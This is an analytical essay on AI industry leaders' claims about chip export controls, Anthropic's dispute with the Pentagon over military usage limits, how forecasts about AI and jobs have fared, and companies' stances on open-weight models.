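Huang's position has hardly changed since 2023. In the week of his graduation speech in Taiwan, he told the *Financial Times* that the controls had tied Nvidia's hands, and that if China couldn't buy American chips it would build its own. In April 2026 he still called conceding the market "a disservice to our country," according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

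The best version of this argument is more about software and habit than lost sales. Programmers write AI software for a particular family of chips, and moving it to another is slow and expensive. As long as Chinese developers use Nvidia's chips, their tools and models will run best on American hardware, which gives anyone abroad who adopts those models a reason to buy that hardware. If the United States cuts them off, they will write for Huawei's chips instead. Huawei will then gain customers, revenue and thousands of engineers finding faults in its chips, and in time it will be able to export a complete alternative. On this view, the United States would gain a few years from the controls but eventually lose the industry.

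Huang also says that sales to China pay for American research, which is his weakest point. Nvidia isn't short of money for research without them. Its revenue for the quarter to October 2026 was $115.8 billion, twice as much as a year before, and almost none of it came from Chinese data centres.

The revenue-sharing deals are hard to reconcile with either side's principles. A 25 percent payment doesn't reduce any danger that an H200 in China poses to American security, and if the chip poses none, there is no security reason to require a licence. Huang accepted the payment because he preferred it to no sales, which is reasonable for a business but isn't evidence about the national interest.

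### Amodei's case for them

Amodei published "On DeepSeek and Export Controls" in January 2025, when many commentators thought the Chinese company DeepSeek had proved the controls useless by training a strong model cheaply. He replied that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls several-fold every year, and that DeepSeek was roughly on that trend. Developers spend the savings on more capable models, so chips remain scarce however efficient the methods become. He expected AI better than almost all humans at almost everything to need millions of chips, and to arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get that many chips, both it and the United States would have such systems, but if it couldn't, the United States and its allies might take a lasting lead, because AI would help them build better AI.

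In "The Adolescence of Technology" he added that China was several years behind in producing advanced chips in quantity, and that those years probably mattered most. He also thought a lead would give democracies room to build powerful AI more carefully. That works only if they use some of the lead to be careful, which no export rule can ensure.

Amodei and Huang therefore disagree largely about timing. Suppose the controls hold China back for five years but leave it with a strong chip industry of its own. Amodei's policy looks better if AI transforms military power within those five years, while Huang's looks better if that takes twenty. A reader who finds Amodei's forecasts of rapid progress implausible has less reason to support his export policy.

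Anthropic has its own reasons to favour export controls. Chinese developers offer cheap or free alternatives to Claude, and Anthropic's suppliers might buy the chips that don't go to China. Microsoft, another huge buyer of chips, reportedly backed a bill in 2025 that would have made Nvidia serve American customers before Chinese ones. But Anthropic also gave up revenue, several hundred million dollars by Amodei's estimate, when it stopped serving majority Chinese-owned companies in September 2025. At Davos in January 2026, two months after Nvidia had agreed to invest in Anthropic, Amodei compared selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. He probably wouldn't have said that if he thought only of Anthropic's profits.

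### How the claims have fared

Huang's clearest factual error was about smuggling. When Anthropic wrote in April 2025 that smugglers had hidden chips in fake baby bumps and packed them with live lobsters, Nvidia dismissed this as "tall tales". In May Huang said there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that, regretfully, he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia's chips into China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He also said he had learned in 2024 that the government was investigating Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore, for diverting chips.

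The investigation into Megaspeed doesn't prove wrongdoing, and the company denies any. Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, and Huang maintains that Nvidia never knowingly sold to companies that diverted chips, according to CBS News' *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee*. Still, his 2025 denial seems firmer than what he knew at the time justified. He resigned in November 2026, partly because of his undisclosed relationship with a Megaspeed executive, and Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November. A committee of independent directors is still investigating reports that he was the target of a foreign intelligence effort, and a separate committee now oversees export compliance.

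Huang also argued that selling to China would keep it dependent on American technology, but Beijing weakened that argument by restricting imports of the H200 once Washington allowed its sale. A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne describes around 600,000 of the chips waiting in Hong Kong for Chinese approval. Huang can plausibly answer that Beijing learned from the controls not to rely on American suppliers, but China had made self-sufficiency in chips an official goal by 2015, seven years before the first controls. Chinese internet companies, however, were still buying H200s where they could, so domestic chips evidently don't yet meet their needs.

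Amodei's forecast also has problems. He expected the controls to be giving America a commanding lead by July 2026, but that month a Chinese developer released Kimi K3, which Axios described as performing at the frontier. He responded by calling for tighter limits on chips and on distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers. Stricter controls might work if smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation explain Kimi K3, but they will achieve less than he hopes if Chinese engineers have learned to build strong models with less computing power. Both explanations are probably partly true, and nobody outside the Chinese companies has the figures to tell how much each contributed. The new rule on remote access offers a partial test, because Chinese developers should fall behind over the next year or two if they were relying on rented chips.

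### From one autocratic regime to two camps

The essays began to discuss China gradually. In 2023, OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond" warned that a misaligned superintelligence could do grievous harm to the world, and that "an autocratic regime with a decisive superintelligence lead could do that too". It named no country and treated the two dangers as comparable. OpenAI wanted governments to have insight into large training runs, and expected that developers would need to coordinate on slowing down at critical moments.

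Altman's "Who will control the future of AI?" (*Washington Post*, July 2024) expanded a point that had previously taken half a sentence into a full essay. He wrote that either the United States and its allies would shape AI or authoritarian governments would, and that there was "no third option". He wanted better security at AI laboratories, much more public and private investment in data centres and power, clear rules on exporting chips and investing abroad, and new international bodies to set norms. The security measures would burden OpenAI, but the investment would pay for what it needs most. His proposals no longer included slowing down together, which had been part of the 2023 essay.

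Three months later, in "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies secure its chip supply, deny chips to adversaries and use AI to gain military superiority. The coalition would then offer the benefits of AI to countries willing to join. Amodei asked far more of the state than Altman did, and he assumed that democracies would use overwhelming power well. He seems to have seen this problem, since in January 2026 he wrote that democracies should use AI for defence except in ways that would make them resemble their autocratic opponents, and he singled out mass surveillance and propaganda aimed at their own citizens.

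Readers can check the companies' use of "democratic" against the governments they do business with. Chatham House notes that the US government and OpenAI promote data centres built on "democratic AI rails" in Norway and the United Arab Emirates. Hereditary rulers govern the Emirates. Anthropic has made a similar compromise. In July 2025 Amodei told staff in a leaked memo that Anthropic would seek investment from Gulf states even though this would probably enrich dictators, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested that September. He distinguished between taking Gulf states' money and building the most important data centres on their territory, which he still opposed. The distinction is real, but in practice both companies use "democracies" to mean something closer to "America's partners".

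### Military rules and contracts

OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company removed the phrase. It kept a ban on using its services to develop weapons or harm people, and said that some national security work, such as a cybersecurity project with a Pentagon research agency, fitted its mission. By December 2024 it was working with the arms maker Anduril on defences against drones, and in June 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. OpenAI had not promised to keep the old ban. A usage policy binds customers, and the company can change it at any time, so a dated copy is useful to anyone relying on one.

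Microsoft has been more consistent. Smith wrote in 2018 that the company would sell its best technology to the American military, and Nadella repeated this a few months later when employees objected to a contract for augmented-reality headsets. In 2021 the Army agreed to buy headsets for up to $22 billion, though Anduril has since taken over the programme. Microsoft does set limits. In September 2025 it cut off some services to an Israeli military unit, at some commercial risk, but only after *The Guardian* revealed that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Smith said Microsoft did not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians in any country.

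Anthropic was working with the military well before its dispute with the Pentagon. In November 2024 it agreed to supply Claude to defence and intelligence agencies through Palantir, a data-analysis software company, and in July 2025 it signed its own $200 million Pentagon contract. It also loosened its terms for national security customers but kept two prohibitions, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The second is narrower than Microsoft's rule because it covers only Americans.

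### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its timeline from the appeals court's opinion. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered Pentagon staff to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave him until the 27th to accept. According to press reports, he threatened to label Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain if Amodei refused, or to compel the company under a law meant for wartime production.

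Amodei refused on 26 February. He said in a public statement that current AI was not reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons, though such weapons might one day be necessary, and that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. The Pentagon argued that the law already sets the limits and that a supplier should not add its own. This is a serious argument, because voters can remove a government but not a chief executive, and an army can't easily plan around limits set by a contractor. But companies often refuse terms, and the government was free to buy from another supplier.

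The next day Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March, and on 6 March the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days. Chatham House notes that no American company had received this label before. Government lawyers argued that Anthropic might alter or disable Claude during an operation if it thought the military had crossed the company's limits.

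OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified systems within hours of Trump's order. Altman said it contained the same two principles, but the published wording allowed all lawful purposes. It ruled out directing autonomous weapons only where law or policy required human control, so the government can weaken that limit by changing its own policy. After criticism, Altman conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added an explicit ban on deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI also opposed the label on Anthropic.

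Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk under two legal powers. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed the kind of risk the law covers. Anthropic disagreed and said it was considering further review. The government needs only one valid designation to keep Claude out of its military systems. In June the White House had also told agencies to end contracts with any AI company that limits how the government uses its technology, which exposes OpenAI and Microsoft to the same demand.

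### Was the refusal a costly signal?

Losing the contract was a minor sacrifice. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $14 billion a year in February 2026, so even the full $200 million would have been under 2 percent of one year's sales. The label put much more at risk. Anthropic's finance chief told the court that the government's actions might reduce 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. After the September ruling, lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* suggested that contractors consider dropping Anthropic's products altogether. Amodei's intent should be judged by what he expected when he refused, and Hegseth had already made the threat by then.

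Anthropic's refusal set it apart from competitors that faced similar demands. Musk's xAI accepted "all lawful use", and OpenAI accepted it with qualifications. Amodei had published his objection to domestic surveillance a month before the ultimatum, so he didn't invent the principle for the dispute.

There is evidence on the other side. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the military had used Claude, through Palantir, in the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Chatham House mentions reports that Anthropic's engineers were helping the National Security Agency use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries while the company was fighting the Pentagon in court. Anthropic also said that its two prohibitions had not, as far as it knew, affected a single government mission, so keeping them had done the company little harm until Hegseth objected. The refusal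 also benefited Anthropic. Claude rose to the top of Apple's list of free apps that weekend, and the company gained goodwill among engineers whom every AI company wants to hire.

None of this contradicts what Anthropic said, because it never claimed to oppose military work. It had promised to stay out of two particular activities, and it accepted a serious risk to do so. That makes the refusal stronger evidence than the decision to withhold Mythos, which carried no threat of punishment. But the refusal is evidence only about those two limits, and a reader can learn very little from it about whether Anthropic would refuse to help with the surveillance of foreigners, or with weapons that a human nominally supervises.

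## Checking the forecasts about jobs and industries

Leaders rarely word their forecasts about jobs precisely enough for anyone to say afterwards who was right. In one respect, though, these forecasts are simpler to judge than Anthropic's refusal. To judge the refusal, a reader has to work out what Amodei expected to lose by it, but a speaker's motives don't affect whether a forecast comes true.

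### How to score a forecast

Before looking at what happened, the reader should write down the forecast's exact words, its deadline, the probability the leader gave and the measure that will decide whether it was right. Many forecasts about AI look right on one measure and wrong on another, and someone who already knows the figures will be tempted to pick the measure that suits them. If the leader left something out, the reader can make a fair guess and label it as a guess.

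The usual way to score a forecast that has all four is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability, written as a number from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. If one person gives an event a 65 percent chance, another gives it 10 percent, and it happens, the first scores about 0.12 and the second 0.81.

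| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | (1 − 0.65)² = 0.12 | 0.65² = 0.42 |
| 10% | (1 − 0.10)² = 0.81 | 0.10² = 0.01 |

Under this rule, forecasters who exaggerate should expect worse scores. Someone who believes an event has a 65 percent chance, and says so, should expect an average score of about 0.23. If he claims 90 percent to sound bolder, he should expect 0.29, which is worse. Judging a forecaster's skill requires an average over many forecasts, because events with a 65 percent chance fail to happen about a third of the time.

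Most executives never give a probability, so nobody can score their forecasts this way. A forecast that something "could" or "may" happen is compatible with any outcome. Amodei made a rare exception in an interview on 10 March 2025, whose transcript the Council on Foreign Relations published. He was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident that within two, three or perhaps four years, AI would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields and do any job that people can do remotely. That gives him until March 2029 at the latest. If we take his probability as 75 percent, he will score 0.06 if AI does both by then and 0.56 if it doesn't.

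### What the companies predicted in 2023

Anthropic made the broadest claim, writing that if its view of AI progress was correct, "most or all knowledge work may be automatable in the not-too-distant future". It gave no date, and "automatable" describes what AI could do, not what employers will do with it, so full employment wouldn't contradict the claim. Anthropic also gave no numerical probability, saying only that its overall picture might be "completely wrongheaded" but was more likely right than not.

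OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond" listed "how to deal with job displacement" among the major questions society would face. The phrase implies that some displacement will happen but doesn't say how much or when. In Microsoft's blueprint, Smith presented AI mainly as a tool to assist people and wanted broad access to AI skills, so that growth would include everyone. He predicted neither job losses nor job gains, so there is no jobs forecast to check.

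Huang made many more predictions to the graduates, naming prompt engineering, running "AI factories" and AI safety engineering as new occupations (Shin, 2023, *Nvidia's CEO just gave a graduation speech about the future of work*). People now work in AI safety and run data centres for AI. But by April 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* was calling prompt engineering, the job of wording requests to a chatbot, obsolete.

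Huang's best-known line, that people would lose their jobs to someone expert in using AI, is impossible to test. If a firm cuts its ten clerks to two who use AI, the other eight have lost their jobs both to the software and to their two colleagues. His prediction that slow companies would perish has a similar flaw, because it has no deadline and people will tend to call whichever companies survive agile. Mollman (2023), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says 2023 is a 'perfect year to graduate'*, reported that Huang also predicted 2023 would be a "perfect year to graduate", but no statistic measures that.

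His forecast about computers was much more precise. He said that accelerated machines would replace over a trillion dollars' worth of traditional ones within a decade, so by May 2033. Nvidia alone sold $115.8 billion worth of products in the quarter to October 2026, and at that rate it would sell a trillion dollars' worth in a little over two years. The forecast looks safe if all new AI computers count, but it is harder to judge if only those that replace older machines count, because companies have built many of the new data centres in addition to their existing ones.

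### Amodei's forecast about code

In the same March 2025 interview, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing "90 percent of the code" in three to six months, or by 10 September 2025 at the latest. He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially ..." of it. He said programmers would still have to specify what a program should do and judge whether its design was secure, but he expected AI to take over those tasks eventually.

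Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. If he meant the whole software industry, he was far off. DX, which sells tools for measuring programmers' productivity, asks developers each quarter what share of their merged code (code accepted into a shared project) was written by AI without major human changes. DX's *AI-assisted engineering Q4 impact report* gives an average of 22 percent at 266 companies for the last quarter of 2025, just after the deadline. The figure was 27.4 percent in the *AI-assisted engineering Q1 impact report* and more than half in the *AI in engineering Q2 2026 benchmarks research readout*.

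These are developers' own estimates, and DX warned in *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* that developers may exaggerate if they think AI use makes them look good. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), published in *Science*, examined the code itself, using a program trained to recognise AI-written functions in the programming language Python. Based on more than 30 million contributions by 160,097 developers, it estimated that AI wrote 29 percent of new functions in the United States. That is also far below 90 percent, but Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* dates the estimate to the end of 2024, before Amodei spoke.

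A narrower measure gives a much lower number. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) counts only contributions that someone explicitly marked as involving AI, across 5,682 widely used open-source projects. The share rose from 0.48 percent in August 2025 to 5.32 percent in July 2026. Many developers don't mark their use of AI, so these figures are minimums.

In October 2025 Amodei defended the forecast by saying it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some of its customers. When the interviewer asked whether he meant all of Anthropic's code, he answered, "on many teams". Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* drew on Amodei's statements and on conversations with Anthropic employees. It estimated that AI wrote around half of the merged lines of code across the company and about 90 percent on a minority of teams. Including short scripts that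 people run once and throw away might bring the company-wide share close to 90 percent.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026, fourteen months after the forecast, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's merged code, up from low single digits before February 2025. That is lower than the "pretty much 100%" that Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, had given for the company that January, as Fortune (2026) reported. The company's written count is better evidence than remarks by its staff, including its chief executive.

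Amodei gave no probability, so Redwood Research estimated one. "Three to six months" suggests that he thought the event about equally likely before or after four and a half months, and so perhaps 65 percent likely within six. On that reading his Brier score is 0.42, worse than the 0.25 he would have got by guessing 50 percent. One such miss wouldn't matter much if he had admitted it, and Redwood Research was more troubled by his claim to have been right. It also worried that criticism like its own would discourage leaders from making specific forecasts, and promised to praise those who made them.

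The forecast was right about the direction of change, which many of its critics had not expected. In Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), a commentator who had saved the quotation for a year to mock it concluded that Amodei had come closer than expected. Amodei told the Dwarkesh Podcast in early 2026 that AI had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there". An error of one or two years is small for a forecast about the next decade, but it is two to four times the six months he had allowed in his forecast about code.

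He went further at Davos in January 2026, saying that AI might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of software engineering from start to finish. A month later Cherny said that the job title "software engineer" could disappear by the end of 2026, according to *'It's going to be painful for a lot of people'* (Munis, 2026). With less than four weeks left in the year, employers are still hiring people under that title.

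### Half of entry-level office jobs

On 28 May 2025, Axios published Amodei's most famous forecast, that AI "could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and push unemployment to 10–20 percent within one to five years. The wording is the reporters' summary of an interview, but Amodei has repeated the substance often enough for readers to hold him to it. The five-year period ends in May 2030.

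The forecast makes two claims that need separate measures. The unemployment claim is easy to check because the government publishes the rate every month. The government doesn't publish a count of entry-level white-collar jobs, and the nearest substitute is employment among people in their early twenties in occupations that AI can partly do. Half of those jobs could disappear without unemployment reaching 10 percent if young people took other work or stayed in education, since the official rate counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for a job.

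Huang said in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said. He accused Amodei of presenting AI as so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei called this an "outrageous lie" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*). Huang's view had hardly changed since his graduation speech, and he still gave no numbers. In September 2026 he called AI leaders "irresponsible" for spreading "doomsday narratives" and suspected them of "ulterior reasons", according to a headline in Fortune.

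Altman changed his view more. In "The Gentle Singularity" of June 2025, he expected "whole classes of jobs going away", though in a world that was growing richer very quickly. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* reported that by May 2026 he was "delighted to be wrong". He had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then. He deserves credit for the admission, which few leaders make, but it was easy because he had never named a figure or a date. In the same week, the Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah told a conference at the Vatican that there was "a real possibility" of AI displacing human labour "at very large scale".

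Amodei's position shifted more during these months than the split suggests. In January 2026 he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May he argued that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, people will do the remaining 10 percent and become about ten times as productive. In June he wrote of a "decent possibility" of significant and lasting job loss. These statements are compatible if AI first helps workers and later replaces them, as he had said about programmers in 2025. But Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026), which appeared with the June essay, acknowledged that some displacement might be unavoidable, "though we cannot say how much", which leaves the range of 10–20 percent without a firm basis.

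Puri (2026) reported the warning again on 25 November 2026, in *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years*. If the five years restart with each report, the deadline has already moved back eighteen months, to November 2031, and the forecast can never fail. The original deadline of May 2030 is therefore the one to check the forecast against.

### What the employment figures show

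Some of the best evidence against a rapid collapse comes from Anthropic. In March 2026 its economists published a study that used the US government's monthly household survey to compare unemployment in the most exposed quarter of occupations with the rest. They measured exposure by how many of an occupation's tasks people were already using Claude to do. Fortune (2026) reported that a rise in unemployment from 3 to 6 percent in the exposed group would have been clearly detectable, and that no such rise had happened.

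Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, updated this in July and again found no relative deterioration. Unemployment was 4.2 percent in June 2026, there were about as many vacancies as unemployed people, and he didn't expect AI to make unemployment "noticeably higher a year from now". *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) attributes the gap between Amodei's forecast and the figures partly to AI's uneven abilities. Every occupation on the government's list includes tasks that Claude doesn't handle, and people still have to direct it and catch its mistakes.

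To reach even 10 percent, unemployment would have to rise by 5.8 percentage points, or about ten million people. Anthropic's own model shows how much would have to change for that to happen. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, simulate an economy in which AI takes over a growing share of mental work and the workers it displaces have to look for jobs in other occupations. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) gives the results for 2030:

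| Scenario | AI's part in the economy's work | GDP compared with no AI | Unemployment in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | Little effect on jobs | 1.6% larger | About 0.1 points higher |
| Substantial | 12% of tasks, mostly replacing workers | 8.3% larger | 4.6% |
| Extreme | Nearly a third, mostly replacing workers | 32% larger | Nearly 12% |

Only the extreme scenario reaches Amodei's range, and it barely does. The scenarios show that his forecast requires employers to hand nearly a third of the economy's work to AI by 2030. They don't refute the forecast, because they illustrate what would follow from different assumptions about AI.

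Young workers are the main exception to the reassuring figures. In "Canaries in the Coal Mine?" (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson and two Stanford colleagues used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to track employment by age and occupation. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 13 percent relative to less exposed ones after late 2022, even within the same firms. Older workers in the same occupations did not see such a fall. According to Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency, Anthropic's March study similarly found that people aged 22 to 25 were 14 percent less likely to find work in exposed occupations, though the result was only marginally significant.

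The relative fall of 13 percent is worrying, and it affects the group Amodei warned about. But it is far less than half, and AI may not have caused all of it. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose in 2022, which would also have hurt young programmers first. Comparing workers within the same firm removes the effect of a bad year for the whole company, but not the effect of a company deciding to stop training beginners for reasons other than AI.

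Layoff announcements are the weakest evidence, because the number attributed to AI depends on the reasons companies choose to give. Employers cited AI for nearly 55,000 American job cuts in 2025, according to figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas in the Miami Herald. That was under 5 percent of the roughly 1.2 million cuts they announced that year. Sophia Velastegui, formerly Microsoft's chief AI officer, told Axios that AI was becoming a convenient explanation for any reduction in staff. She also pointed out that AI "costs a lot of money", which layoffs can offset. Layoffs that help pay for data centres happen because of AI, but they don't mean that AI is doing the work of the people who were laid off.

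In May 2026, software engineering openings on the job site Indeed were up more than 18 percent from a year earlier, while all openings were down 4.3 percent. Yet the forecasts imply that programmers should be among the first to lose their jobs. LinkedIn's economist credits AI with around 1.3 million new job postings, but Microsoft owns LinkedIn and has an interest in that conclusion.

**The forecasts as of early December 2026**

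| Forecast | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2023: society will have to deal with job displacement | None | Untestable; a question more than a forecast |
| Anthropic, March 2023: most or all knowledge work "may be automatable" | None | Untestable |
| Microsoft, May 2023: AI will assist people, who need new skills | None | Untestable |
| Huang, May 2023: AI will create new occupations | None | Met, though prompt engineering faded |
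| Huang, May 2023: people will lose jobs to AI experts, and slow companies will perish | None | Untestable |
| Huang, May 2023: accelerated computers will replace over $1 trillion of traditional ones | May 2033 | Not yet due; sales are ahead of the pace needed |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Missed, for the industry and for Anthropic as a whole |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI "may" write essentially all code | March 2026 | Untestable because of "may"; it didn't happen |
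| Amodei, March 2025: AI matches Nobel winners in many fields (70–80%) | March 2029 | Not yet due |
| Amodei, May 2025: half of entry-level office jobs gone, unemployment at 10–20% | May 2030 | Not yet due; the figures are far from it |
| Altman, June 2025: whole classes of jobs will go | None | Untestable; he has conceded that losses were smaller than he expected |
| Amodei, January 2026: AI does most or all software engineering | January 2027 | Not yet due |
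| Cherny, February 2026: the title "software engineer" could disappear | End of 2026 | Not yet due; almost certain to fail |
| McCrory, July 2026: AI won't noticeably raise unemployment | July 2027 | Not yet due |

### Who gains from warnings and reassurance

An AI company leader who warns that AI will replace office workers is also claiming that the company's product works. Amodei gave Axios his May 2025 interview a week after Anthropic released a new version of Claude, following a day on stage promoting what Claude could do. If they believe him, employers have a reason to buy Claude before their competitors do, and investors have a reason to value Anthropic highly.

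Amodei has backed his warning with a proposal that would cost Anthropic money. He suggested to Axios that the government take perhaps 3 percent of AI companies' revenue from the use of their models, and admitted that this was "not in my economic interest". At Anthropic's February 2026 sales rate, it would have cost the company about $420 million a year. That was only an idea, but in June Anthropic committed an initial $200 million to research on how AI affects jobs and the economy, according to *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself to pay for the jobs its AI destroys* (Huamani, 2026). This is a real expense, but it equals about five days of revenue at the February rate and is also good publicity.

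Reassurance is just as useful to those who offer it. Huang's customers need public consent to build data centres, and Microsoft sells Copilot to managers whose staff might refuse to use a tool that threatens their jobs. iFeng's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失* (2026) cites a Business Insider report that Altman and Amodei both softened their tone on jobs while their companies were preparing to go public. The timing is consistent with self-interest, but the employment figures had also been better than either man expected, which is a good reason to soften a forecast.

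McCrory's findings are harder to explain by interest alone, because he published them under his own name and they go against his chief executive's best-known prediction. Still, Anthropic now has a leader who expects severe disruption and an economist who expects none within a year, so one of them will probably look right whatever happens. It makes sense to judge the two men separately and give the company no credit for whichever forecast succeeds.

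A company's own staffing is a useful check, since its leaders know what its AI can do and can act on that knowledge. Anthropic's experience so far supports McCrory better than Amodei. In October 2025 Amodei said that when Claude writes 90 percent of the code, "you need just as many software engineers", and perhaps more, according to Briefly's *Anthropic CEO says 90% of code written by teams at the company*. But Anthropic is growing unusually fast, and an insurance company with steady sales might well keep fewer engineers. The same caution applies to Huang's promise to Nvidia staff in November 2025 that they would still have work if they automated every task they could. Nvidia was hiring thousands of people at the time, but its sales were also rising fast.

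Microsoft's actions fit less well with its description of AI as an assistant. In May 2025 it announced that it would lay off about 6,000 people, many of them engineers. It announced about 9,000 more layoffs that July, a week before Smith launched the company's programme to teach people AI skills. Nadella told employees that total headcount was roughly unchanged because Microsoft was also hiring, so the cuts don't prove that AI replaced anyone. In February 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told the *Financial Times* that AI would fully automate most office tasks within 12 to 18 months. If he is right, by August 2027 AI will be doing most of those tasks itself rather than assisting the people who do them.

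The sharpest contrast is at Meta, which had just cut a tenth of its workforce when Zuckerberg predicted plentiful jobs in August 2026. Slashdot quotes him as writing that he didn't understand why anyone who expected AI to eliminate most jobs would "rush to build that future". The cuts don't contradict his forecast, since employment can grow elsewhere while one company shrinks, but the people Meta laid off still had to find those jobs.

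## Checking statements on open source and open weights

Zuckerberg responds to fears of powerful AI by arguing that everyone should have access to it, and for years Meta provided that access by publishing its models' weights. Huang and Nadella also support open models, while Amodei wants the most capable ones tested before release. Releases are public, so readers can compare what a leader says about openness with what his company has released.

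### Reading a release record

"Open" can mean several things. A company can give people access to a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' software send requests to the model, without releasing the weights. A company that publishes the weights may still withhold the training data and attach conditions. Meta's licence for its Llama models, for example, required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission.

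A reader should look up what the company released, under what licence, and how far the release was behind the company's best model at the time. What the company withholds is just as important, especially if that is where its profits come from. The reader can then ask which of the company's products sell better when other firms' models are free.

### Why a free model can be good for business

Economists call two goods complements when people use them together, like printers and ink. If one gets cheaper, people buy more of the other. AI models and computing power are complements, so a company that sells computing power gains when models are free.

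Suppose an AI service costs $30,000 a year for computing and $40,000 for the model. At $70,000 in total, 30 businesses buy the service, and each $1,000 reduction adds one more buyer. If a free model of the same quality appears, the total falls to $30,000 and 70 businesses buy the service.

| | Paid model | Free model |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses that buy | 30 | 70 |
| Revenue from computing | $900,000 | $2.1 million |
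| Revenue from the model | $1.2 million | $0 |

The computing firm more than doubles its sales, and the model's seller loses all of its sales. A company that sold both would take in $2.1 million either way but have more than twice as many customers to serve.

This predicts that Nvidia will strongly support open models. Microsoft should be more divided, because free models bring customers to its cloud and lower the cost of building Copilot, but threaten its investments in OpenAI and Anthropic. It also predicts that OpenAI and Anthropic will welcome free models only if those models are clearly worse than their own, or if the alternative would harm them more.

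The prediction is about free models and doesn't extend to more efficient ones. If the paid model in the example needed half as much computing and its price stayed the same, 45 businesses would buy it, and the computing firm's sales would fall to $675,000.

### Positions from 2023 to 2025

In "Planning for AGI and beyond", OpenAI said it wanted to promote the use of AI by "putting models in our API, open-sourcing them, etc." It argued that wide access would decentralise power and lead to more and better research. But it had already begun to publish less about its models, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's CEO says governments should be aware of AI training* noted, and planned to keep doing so. It still planned some open releases, like that of its speech-recognition model Whisper. Three weeks after the essay, OpenAI released GPT-4 without disclosing its size, training data or hardware, citing both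 competition and safety.

OpenAI's founders had discussed withholding research early on, although the company's name makes doing so look like a betrayal. In a 2016 email that OpenAI published during its dispute with Musk (quoted in Fortune, 2024), Ilya Sutskever wrote that "Open" meant everyone should benefit from AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk agreed. The public couldn't have known this. When OpenAI launched in December 2015, it said it would encourage its researchers to publish their work.

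In another email, from October 2022, Altman told OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, before the startup Stability AI or someone else did. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded", according to the text Willison (2026) reproduced from the evidence in Musk's lawsuit. GPT-3 was more than two years old by then, so OpenAI would have lost little by giving away something similar, while a new competitor might have lost its whole business. The email shows that Altman also saw an open release as a way to hold back competitors, but it doesn't prove that his public case for access was insincere.

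Microsoft's 2023 blueprint would have made it hard to develop open models, although Smith didn't propose to ban them. He wanted licensed developers of highly capable models to keep monitoring them after release, which is nearly impossible once other people have copies. GeekWire, a technology news site in Seattle, pointed out that few companies had staff to match Microsoft's for handling a licensing process. That October Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, organised a statement in which researchers and developers argued that openness makes AI safer and that the wrong regulation could concentrate power.

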